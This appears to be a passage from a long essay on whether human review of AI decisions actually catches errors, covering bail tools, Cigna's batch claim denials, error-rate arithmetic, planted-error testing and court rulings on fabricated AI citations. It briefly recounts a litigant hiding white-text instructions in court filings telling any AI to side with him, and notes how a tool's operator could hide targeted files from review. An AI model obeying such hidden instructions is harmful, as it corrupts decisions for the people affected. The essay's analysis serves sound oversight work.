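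The same tool can do better than a judge on one of these comparisons and worse on the other. Suppose 10 of 100 defendants would offend if released. A tool correctly ranks those 10 as the riskiest, but its designers have set a strict cut-off, so it recommends bail for the top 30. It misses no offenders but recommends 20 unnecessary bail orders, which count as 20 mistakes. A judge imposes bail on 20 people, including seven of the offenders. She makes 13 unnecessary orders and misses three offenders, for a total of 16 mistakes, fewer than the tool. But if the tool had also picked 20 people, it would have caught all 10 offenders and made only 10 mistakes. The tool is better than the judge at identifying risky defendants, but its designers chose a worse cut-off than she did.

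The Kentucky and Wisconsin findings are easier to reconcile. Albright measured whether a recommendation changed judges' decisions, while Ben-Michael and colleagues measured whether it made decisions more accurate. Kentucky's recommendation also came from the legislature, so judges there had more reason to think it would protect them.

Judges in Wisconsin held hearings, while judges in Utah had only written documents. A hearing gives a judge information that the score leaves out, but also more chances to be misled by a defendant's manner. The recorded outcomes also depend on local policing, because an offence counts only if it leads to an arrest or citation.

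In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on risk assessments in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. An earlier review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but rated more than half of them at serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges rely on the tools too much, and think this should ease fears of automation bias.

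That conclusion is reasonable for the average judge using these tools. But the average effect can be small even if some judges follow the tool too readily and others ignore it, and Angelova and colleagues found large differences between judges in one courthouse system. Frequent overriding also doesn't mean that judges catch the tool's errors. For most of the judges in the study, the problem was overconfidence in their own judgment.

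### Officials and judges using language models

A risk assessment gives a judge a few numbers, while a language model can process the whole case file and generate an argument for a decision. Researchers have only begun to test how officials respond to such arguments.

A promising trial involves debt cases in Los Angeles, where most defendants never respond and the creditor asks to win by default. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases that creditors had won this way. The court should have rejected 4% outright, reduced the award in 10%, and required corrections from the creditor before granting judgment in 32%. The human reviewers who missed these errors had no AI recommendations to defer to.

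Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the passage it relied on. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The students had more time than court staff do, so the effect could differ in a busy courthouse. The task also suits this kind of help because a reviewer can click on the highlighted passage and check whether it contains, for example, the date of the last payment. A reviewer can't check a bail prediction this way because the file doesn't record whether the defendant will come back to court.

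*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One group received an AI legal assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and general training on law and technology, and the third received only the general training. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it four times as much as those who had it with only general training. Their use also shifted toward tasks such as improving a text and away from open legal questions, where a made-up answer is harder to detect.

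Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases, with an increase of 1,848 a year, or 6.3%, at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality did not get worse. But Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether judges caught the assistant's mistakes. A case decided on an invented precedent would still count as resolved if neither side noticed the error.

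Experiments outside the courts come closer to testing how well people catch bad recommendations. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference only slightly. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion reached the correct answer only 29% of the time. A judge who distrusts a draft ruling still has to find the right one, whereas a benefits clerk who senses that something is wrong can at least hold the payment decision while she checks.

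Fact-checkers did better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). With one form of AI help, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, about the same as their 61.5% without help. The assistant's search results and evidence may have been useful even when its verdict was wrong.

How well people catch a bad recommendation also depends on how obvious the mistake is. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who used a language model to report illegal online content and had to identify the law the content broke. Their odds of choosing correctly were about ten times higher when the AI's wrong suggestion was plainly off the subject than when it was a near miss. Better models make fewer absurd mistakes, so a growing share of their mistakes may be near misses.

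The evidence on older tools applies only partly to language models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most risk assessments in use are simple statistical formulas. In one review, pretrial tools had a 64% to 73% chance of scoring a defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court as riskier than one who did not, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge can learn what such a formula leaves out and give its score less weight. A language model may be given the same affidavit as the judge, which leaves her less information to add, and the reasons it gives sound like a colleague's.

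The finding that judges often ignore risk assessments is therefore weak evidence that they will ignore a well-written draft. The Wisconsin finding that a language model did worse than judges is also out of date, because the paper is from October 2024 and models have improved greatly since. Albright's finding about blame probably does carry over, because it depends on who endorses a recommendation, and a court that buys an expensive AI system will be endorsing its advice.

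### Reliance and skill over time

The best long-term evidence from courts suggests that officials do not check a tool less as they get used to it, though many people expect them to. Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study which found that its influence on judges declined over time. This evidence covers only one tool in one state, and the judges may have learned that they disagreed with the tool.

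For AI in general, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) sorted 1,339 reported AI incidents and counted how many each year since 2015 involved people relying on a system without adequate checks. Such a count can show that the problem exists, but not whether an increase comes from greater reliance, wider use of AI or better reporting.

The bail trials were not designed to detect a loss of skill. In Wisconsin and Utah, judges saw the PSA in some cases and not in others. If using it gradually made a judge worse at assessing defendants, she would get worse in both sets of cases, and comparing them might not reveal the decline. To detect it, researchers would have to compare her with judges who had never used the tool, or take it away after a few years and see how well she assessed defendants without it. The same applies to the trained judges in Pakistan,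 whose case numbers could rise while their ability to research a point of law declined.

### What the experiments leave out about misuse

All these studies concern mistakes, biases or ordinary differences between models. None tested whether reviewers would notice that someone had deliberately corrupted a tool, or whether they would refuse to use it if they noticed. The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes closest, because its participants knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate and still followed it as often as they followed the fair one. But they faced no unlawful order, were choosing between strangers in a game, and could not report anything.

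People probably catch deliberate misuse of an AI tool less often than they catch accidental errors. A family wrongly flagged because of a cancelled flight may have a payslip that shows the mistake. Someone who wants to harm particular families can choose ones whose files make the flag look convincing, or make the tool slightly stricter for a whole district. The experiments on near misses and on hiring suggest that reviewers are bad at noticing either.

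An institution can also change what its staff decide without changing their formal powers. Albright cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. After the agency removed the recommendation to release, the release rate fell by 50%. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendation may not account for the whole fall. An official reviewing one person's file would have no way to tell whether such a change was misuse, which depends on the law and the agency's purpose.

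The public may also fail to notice when human review is weak. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate decisions on bail, sentencing and arbitration. Participants rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's, but overall the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. A nominal reviewer could therefore help conceal misuse.

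## What a reviewer needs, and how to test a review

An institution can't tell from the signature on a file whether someone reviewed it carefully. To find out, it can check whether its reviewers have what they need to catch mistakes, and then test how many they catch.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four things a person needs to oversee a system effectively. The first is causal power, meaning that she can take some action that would prevent the harm. The second is epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see the harm coming and know what to do about it. The third is the self-control to choose that action and carry it out. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly. On this account, an official is morally responsible for preventing the harm if she has the first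 three, but not if she lacks any of them, regardless of what she signed.

### What an institution can check

An agency can check a reviewer's power by looking at what happened to her past rejections. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. The benefits official has a pseudo-option if her rejections all go to a manager who approves the files anyway. A reviewer can also be given control too late to use it. The Parliament Magazine reports that in 2018 a self-driving car alerted its operator to take control 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg.

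*Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. An official who has a choice in name only may likewise stop feeling responsible, though the finding is about how people felt, not how well they performed.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break the second condition into whether the reviewer has the right information, notices it, and interprets it correctly. For the travel match, the payroll record has to be in a system she can open and appear on her screen before she decides, and she has to know that a flight booking is not a departure. Training can teach her the last of these. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practising on a system's mistakes helps people spot them later.

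An AI can receive information that its human reviewer doesn't see. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a litigant in Connecticut who added tiny white text to the white background of his court filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court was not using AI. If it had been, a clerk could have read every visible word of the filing and still not known why the AI favoured him.

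Self-control depends heavily on working conditions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is too dull for a normal person to stay focused on. Exhaustion also weakens self-control. An agency can check the length of shifts and the number of files per hour. A heavy caseload also undermines the first two conditions, because the official has no time to read the evidence or misses the chance to step in.

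A reviewer's intentions are the hardest to check. A racist reviewer could overturn good decisions about people she dislikes, but conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates, but can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. An agency can look for such conflicts in its targets and bonuses. It can also check whether officials who frequently override the system are passed over for promotion, and whether overriding takes more paperwork than approving.

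These checks can expose nominal oversight, but passing them does not prove that a review works. The judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study had the authority to overrule the algorithm and knew facts that it lacked, but most of them made its predictions worse.

### Cigna's medical directors

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, gave its doctors the authority to refuse claims but little else that a reviewer needs. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending even 1.4 minutes on each claim would have taken 7,000 hours.

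The system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), relies on a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. Software picks out claims where the treatment and the diagnosis do not match, and a doctor signs the refusals in batches. According to former employees, the doctors did not see patient records, and one said that 50 refusals took about 10 seconds. Each month Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a 2025 court filing, Cigna denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

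One of the refusals was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, about 80% of appeals over prior authorisation succeeded, according to a later ProPublica article. If 5% of patients had appealed PxDx refusals and succeeded as often, their appeals would have reversed only 4% of the refusals, without showing how many of the others were wrong.

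Besides letting mistakes through, the doctors' batch signatures made it profitable for Cigna to refuse small claims it had been paying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse and then a doctor examined, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, and many of the claims were worth about that much. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. A proper review would have wiped out that saving if it cost more than $135 per claim.

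Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, argued that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care, and that reviewing each refusal by hand would make medicine more expensive. If the list is medically sound, that is a fair argument for letting software refuse some claims openly, but not for telling patients that a doctor decided.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this promise because a medical director approved each refusal. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the reading that this wording lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that, on the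 patients' account, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so it has not decided what Cigna did. It also found that three of the six patients had never had a claim go through PxDx, and dismissed their challenge to PxDx. On 30 October 2026 the remaining plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which also mentions a similar class action in Connecticut.

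State legislatures have moved faster. California and Illinois passed laws on AI in health insurance decisions in 2024, and at least four more states followed in 2025, according to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026). President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that seeks to block most state regulation of AI, but states have continued to regulate it. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes new laws in Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Washington's is the most specific about the review. It requires a health professional to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances before refusing a request.

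A weaker law could leave a system like Cigna's in place. An Oklahoma bill, still pending in July 2026, would require a qualified professional to review each decision but would not require independent judgment, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions*. Even the stricter laws may not cover PxDx, because the rules in Iowa, Utah and Washington concern approval before treatment, while PxDx handled bills for care that patients had already received. If a law applies only to "AI", an insurer could also argue that its tool doesn't qualify. Cigna's chief executive told Congress in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial". Indiana's new law avoids that argument by covering any automated tool, but only when an insurer downcodes a claim, which means paying it as a cheaper service.

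As the National Law Review describes them, none of the four new laws requires an insurer to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Washington's comes closest by requiring periodic reviews of the AI's accuracy.

### When review reduces errors

Giving reviewers more time and information is expensive, and it may still leave them doing more harm than good. Suppose a share *p* of the AI's recommendations is wrong. The reviewer catches a share *h* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the correct ones. She removes *p* × *h* errors per file and adds (1 − *p*) × *f*. Her review therefore reduces errors only if

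*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

This restates the earlier rule, that more than half of her overrides must be right, in terms an office can measure separately. It assumes two possible decisions. If there are more, *h* should include only the wrong recommendations that she replaces with the right answer.

Suppose the benefits official has 300 files to review in a 420-minute working day, or 1.4 minutes for each. The AI is wrong in 5% of them, or 15 files. She catches 40% of those errors, which is six, and misses nine. She also overturns 3% of the 285 correct recommendations, or about nine. The result is about 18 wrong decisions, compared with 15 if nobody had reviewed the AI's recommendations.

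Even a 3% rate of false alarms can add more errors than she removes, because she sees 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one. To reduce errors, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one, and she is only about 13 times as likely. If the AI were wrong in 10% of files, she would need a ratio of only more than nine, and she would cut the errors from 30 to about 26. If it were wrong in 1%, she would need a ratio of more than 99, and she would raise the errors from three to about 11.

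A more accurate AI is still worth having, since three errors are better than 30. But an office that upgrades its AI and keeps the same reviewers may lose much of the benefit without noticing.

More time could help. If the office hired two more officials, each would have 4.2 minutes per file. If they then caught 70% of the mistakes and overturned only 1% of the correct recommendations, the number of errors would fall from 15 to about seven. The office would have to measure whether the extra minutes have that effect.

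The two kinds of mistake may also differ in cost. Suppose all 300 recommendations are to stop a payment. A wrongful stop costs a family £600, while wrongly continuing a payment costs the office £200 before the next check. The official prevents six wrongful stops, worth £3,600, and her false alarms cost about £1,700. Her review therefore has a net benefit of about £1,900 before her wages, even though it increases the number of errors. If each wrongly continued payment cost £1,000 instead, her false alarms would cost about £8,600, far more than the wrongful stops she prevents. To decide whether the review is worthwhile, an office has to say how much worse it thinks one mistake is than the other, and many institutions are reluctant to put that in writing.

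### Helping a reviewer judge for herself

One way to keep an official from simply adopting the AI's answer is to have her decide before she sees it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score. The score anchors her judgment, and she becomes more alert to facts that fit it than to facts that don't. If she has already written down her own view, the score cannot have shaped it. The office can also use disagreements between her view and the score to identify files that deserve a closer look.

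The drawback is that she does the whole job unaided, so the AI saves her no time. At 1.4 minutes per file, her first view would often be a guess. When she and the AI disagree, she must still work out which is right.

A prompt that forces her to reflect requires fewer resources. The approve button might stay locked for 30 seconds, or until she has typed the best evidence against the recommendation. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes such interruptions as a way to stop people from acting automatically, but it proposes a framework without testing it. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case for some time before the final decision partly countered anchoring but also made them like the system less. An official who dislikes the prompt and has 300 files a day may soon learn to type "none". The prompt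 should appear for both approvals and overrides, or it will push her towards whichever is quicker.

Explanations of the AI's reasoning have had disappointing results. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to check.

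This suggests that the official needs to see the relevant evidence more than she needs an explanation of the model. "High risk because of travel pattern" gives her nothing to check, whereas "Outbound flight booked on 3 March, no return found, wages paid by a local employer on 28 March" takes seconds to read and shows her the problem. The assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles similarly highlighted the passage it had relied on. But specific evidence can also mislead her, for example if the AI shows the booking and leaves out the wages.

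The kind of help a tool gives may also affect how vigilant reviewers remain over time. In Spatola's own research, tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. A tool that sets out the evidence and leaves the conclusion to the official might avoid this, but it would be slower, so an agency that bought AI to save time may not want it.

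### Second reviewers and doubtful cases

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table uses the same invented day of 300 files and 15 wrong recommendations. Each reviewer is assumed to catch 40% of the wrong recommendations and overturn 3% of the correct ones, and two reviewers are assumed to make their mistakes independently. In the last row, the AI marks 60 files as doubtful, including 10 of the 15 with wrong recommendations.

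| Arrangement | Mistakes caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| One reviewer reads every file | 6 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 9.6 | 16.8 | 22.2 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 2.4 | 0.3 | 12.9 |
| One reviewer reads only the 60 doubtful files | 4 | 1.5 | 12.5 |

Letting either reviewer override the AI catches the most mistakes but produces the most errors overall, because both reviewers' false alarms add up too. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false alarms and adds little work, since the second reviewer needs to see only the 15 or so files a day that the first wants to overturn. But it misses most of the AI's mistakes, and it would be a dangerous rule when the review is meant to catch misuse. If an official thinks an instruction is unlawful, her objection should reach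 someone independent whether or not a colleague agrees with her.

In practice, reviewers are not independent, because they share training and each may assume that the other has done the checking. Gaube and colleagues tried out their template for documenting oversight on a hiring system with two designated overseers, and found a risk that neither would take responsibility. An office can reduce that risk by giving the two different jobs, such as having one check the payroll record and the other the travel data.

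Sending the reviewer only the doubtful files helps for two reasons. Mistakes are more common in these files (one in six in the example, instead of one in 20), so her overrides are more likely to be right. She also has seven minutes per file instead of 1.4. If the extra time raised her catch rate to 60% and cut her false alarms to 2%, only 10 errors would remain.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found it frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer where the AI seemed weak. The workshops had only 12 participants and explored how they experienced the work, so the results don't show which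 approach caught more mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal version, in which the AI proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise a reviewer chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people and AI together were more accurate when the reviewer could choose only from that set. But when the right answer is not in the set, the reviewer cannot choose it even if she knows it.

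All these arrangements depend on the AI marking its mistakes as doubtful. In the example, it marks five of its 15 mistakes as certain, so no human sees those files. Reviewing only doubtful files is an even weaker defence against misuse, because whoever controls the tool can also control which files it marks as doubtful. They could have it mark the files of every family on the minister's list as certain. An office that sends only doubtful cases to a human should therefore add a random sample of the rest, drawn by someone other than the tool's operators.

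### Testing with planted errors

Hopkins would reject any risk assessment that lists "human review" as a safeguard without evidence that the reviewers catch realistic failures under their normal working conditions. An office can get this evidence by taking closed files for which it knows the right answer, attaching a wrong recommendation to each, and slipping them into the ordinary queue. It blocks decisions on these files from taking effect and counts how many of the wrong recommendations the reviewers catch.

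Suppose the office plants 60 errors and its reviewers catch 24, or 40%. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or 12 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 52%. That range may be too wide to show whether review helps. If the reviewers overturn 2% of correct recommendations and the AI is wrong 5% of the time, they must catch more than 38% of its mistakes to correct more errors than they introduce. Halving the margin would take four times as many planted errors. The 40% is also an average for the group. If ten reviewers see six planted errors each, the office learns almost nothing about any one of them, and the bail study found that individuals differ a great deal.

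The office also needs to measure false alarms, because officials who are rewarded only for catching planted errors will learn to overturn every recommendation, including the correct ones. Measuring false alarms takes more files because they are rarer. Estimating a 3% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 files with recommendations known to be correct.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An obvious error, such as a claimant aged 240, tests only whether the reviewer is paying attention. Past mistakes are better, but the office knows only about those that somebody noticed, so they are probably easier to catch than the rest. If planted errors turn up too often, reviewers may become more alert than usual, but spacing them out takes time. At three a day among 300 files, one official would need 20 working days to see all 60. Spatola recommends testing whether users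 can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, so a test in the first week is not enough.

A test should also check whether each correction takes effect. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented cases in an AI-generated draft and removed them, but the uncorrected draft was filed anyway. In the benefits office, catching an error doesn't help a family if the payment still stops. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible.

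The same method could test for misuse. An office could plant a batch of files that all concern members of one campaign group, each with a plausible flag, and see whether anyone reports the pattern. If nobody does, the reviewers may be careless, or they may never see enough of the files together to notice. More training would not fix the second problem, because the fault would be in the office's procedures.

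### What overrides can show

Institutions often know what share of the AI's recommendations their reviewers override, but that rate alone is weak evidence of how well they review. Suppose two officials each override 15 of 300 recommendations, a rate of 5%. One corrects all 15 of the AI's mistakes, while the other overturns 15 correct recommendations and misses 30 errors. A rate close to zero is a warning sign only if the office knows from other evidence that the AI is often wrong.

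The office can learn much more by checking whether the overrides were right. When there are only two possible decisions, the final decisions differ from the AI's recommendations only where someone overrode them, so experienced staff need to re-examine only those files. They should not be told which answer came from the AI. The official with 300 files a day makes about 290 overrides in 20 working days. If 41% of them are right, as in the worked example, the margin of error is about six points, and the office can be fairly confident that her review is adding errors. This check will not reveal the mistakes she missed, so the office still needs planted errors as well.

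### Requiring a test before adoption

The Parliament Magazine article, which appeared while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the law should require randomised trials of human oversight before anyone may use a high-risk system. Files would go at random to an official working alone, to the AI alone, or to an official reviewing the AI. Checking overrides can only compare a reviewed AI with an unreviewed one, but a trial can also show whether officials reviewing the AI decide better than officials working alone.

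Such trials take a lot of work. Suppose officials working alone get 8% of files wrong, and officials reviewing the AI get just under 6% wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the office would need about 2,200 files in each of those two groups. Establishing the right answer for all 4,400, at half an hour each, would take 2,200 hours. A national tax authority about to process millions of files could spare that time, but a small town council might never be able to. Councils that buy the same tool could share a trial, though the results would apply to all of them only if their reviewers had similar training and caseloads.

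A trial also goes out of date if the agency later changes how the review works, as HMRC did after piloting its travel match. A requirement to test oversight would therefore have to apply again after major changes in staffing and caseload, as well as after new versions of the AI. Smaller checks with planted errors could continue between trials.

The article adds that if human oversight cannot prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its current form. That is right for a tool that discriminates. But if a review fails its test because the reviewers add errors to the decisions of a lawful and accurate AI, the office could give them more time or fewer files and test again. If that does not work, it should stop the routine review, say openly that a machine makes these decisions, and assign the reviewers to appeals and random checks. Where the law forbids solely automated decisions,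 the office cannot do this and must either fix the review or stop using the AI.

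## Rules for judges who use AI

If a benefits office uses AI to stop a mother's payments and she challenges the decision in court, the judge may be using AI too. Where the law allows it, an agency can say openly that a machine makes its routine decisions, but court rules generally require a human to decide the case. Courts differ widely over how much AI may do before judgment.

### From filing to judgment

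Suppose the mother has no lawyer and writes her claim by hand. AI can turn it into readable text. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, uses AI this way for handwritten filings, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. People without lawyers brought 49% of that court's appeals last year. The judge still needs access to the original, because the mother could lose her case over a misread date.

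AI can translate a claim written in another language. The High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, allows this despite its strict policy, but a "qualified human officer" must verify the translation, according to Scroll's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making*. The law firm Webber Wentzel reports in *The right to a human judge* that South Africa's judiciary also plans to use AI for translation, transcription, case management and summaries.

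The benefits office may reply with 600 pages of travel data and letters, and the judge may ask AI for a summary. If the summary leaves out the mother's payslip, the judge may never look for it. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes a sensible safeguard used by the American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court. The association's AI summarises what each side has submitted, and the parties check the summary for accuracy. With this check, the mother would spot the missing payslip sooner than a judge would.

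Courts disagree more about legal research. Gujarat allows AI for it, again with verification. News Arena India reports that the chief justice of the High Court of Punjab and Haryana instructed district judges not to use AI tools for research or for writing judgments. Interim guidance for US federal courts lets judges and their staff experiment with AI, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). The guidance recommends independently verifying everything the AI produces and using extreme caution with novel legal questions. To verify the AI's research, the mother's judge would open each case it cites and read the passage.

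Courts disagree most sharply over whether judges may use AI for drafting. LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* quotes Gujarat's policy, which bars AI for "substantive order drafting or judgment preparation". Scroll adds that the ban applies even if a judge reviews the output. In drafting, judges there may use AI only to polish the language. Kerala, another Indian state, also bars its district judges from drafting orders with generative AI, according to BOOM's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide*. Justice Ingrid Opperman reviewed the looser rules in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States for her opinion in the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026). She found that drafting support seems to be generally accepted in those countries, provided the judge verifies the output and remains responsible for the judgment.

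Opperman found no reported case in those four countries of a judge expressly leaving the reasoning or the outcome to AI. She concluded that the guidance in each country strongly suggests this would be unacceptable. Her own case shows that it can be hard to tell whether a judge has done this.

### FJL v TGO

A divorced father in Johannesburg had agreed to pay for his two children's private schooling, but in November 2025 he asked the High Court to let him move them to a public school. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits as a judge temporarily, refused and ordered that the children stay where they were. His attempt to appeal suspended that order. In March 2026 the acting judge refused him permission to appeal and brought the order back into force in the meantime. He then appealed urgently to three judges against its enforcement.

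Shortly before the hearing in May, his lawyers sent the court a list of 11 discrepancies in the March ruling (the table in the judgment has 12 rows). Some real cases had the wrong reference, and some correct references came with quotations from other cases. One case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist, although the acting judge had cited it in five paragraphs. A court researcher and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed the list. The ruling attributed some of the references to the mother's junior counsel, but both sides agreed that she had not supplied them.

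All three judges dismissed the father's appeal on 31 July. Two of them, Wright and Mahosi, held that the order was correct and that moving the children during the school year would harm them, and declined to discuss AI. The court did not have to decide whether the errors made the order void, because both sides' lawyers had accepted that they did not.

Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. She did not ask him because she thought a private conversation between judges would be improper. In her view, he should explain himself to a professional body, where the parties could see what he said.

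She starts from section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which entitles people to have a legal dispute decided by applying the law, in a fair public hearing before a court. Law must be something others can find and check, so the name of a non-existent case is not law. Judges must also give reasons, to guard against arbitrary decisions, and those reasons must reflect the judge's own considered view. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had been denied his right to be heard by a court.

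She could not conclude that, so she relied on the narrower point that the father was entitled to have real law applied to his case. She worked through the question again using cases that exist and reached the same answer as the acting judge.

Her remark about machines does not bind later courts, because the outcome did not depend on it. It also leaves open how much of the work a machine must do to count as the true decision-maker. But the narrower point is useful by itself. An appeal court can correct a badly supported ruling without finding out who or what wrote it.

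Opperman sent her judgment for investigation to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. The constitution's procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. A court can simply stop appointing an acting judge, but that puts no finding on the public record, and he can go on practising law. The council can discipline him even after he stops serving as a judge.

### When the result may be right but the cases are fake

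A Quebec court drew an inference that Opperman would not. A care home and a public health body had taken a dispute to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker chosen by the parties. The care home claimed about C$1.2 million for a period when it had beds available but was not paid. The contract gave it 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement, but it gave notice nearly three years after the health body's final refusal. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

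In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan set aside an arbitrator's award. The health body argued that the court could not conclude that the arbitrator had used AI without expert evidence. Sheehan replied that civil cases are decided on the balance of probabilities. The arbitrator's only legal support for his own reasoning was an article and cases that were all fictitious. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI and given up checking the result. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

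The arbitrator's conclusion may well have been sound. The Quebec Superior Court noted, in rejecting the care home's other argument, that a real 2012 appeal ruling had upheld a similar notice requirement. But a Quebec court may not review the merits of an award, so Sheehan could not keep the result and supply proper reasons, as Opperman did. He could only uphold the award or send the parties to a new arbitrator. He added that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor issue.

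Fake cases are weaker evidence that an arbitrator delegated his decision than the ruling suggests. An arbitrator might reach his own view, ask a chatbot for supporting cases and fail to check them. That would be careless and would deprive the parties of a proper review of the law, but the arbitrator would still have made the decision. Sheehan argues more convincingly that an arbitrator who had looked for the cases and failed to find them might have reconsidered.

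India's Supreme Court went further in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). It examined six precedents that an insolvency tribunal had relied on. Three did not exist, and the other three were real cases with invented paragraphs. An appeal tribunal had repeated the list in its own ruling without noticing. The Supreme Court held that a ruling based on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if "an iota" of it enters the process and whether or not it affects the outcome.

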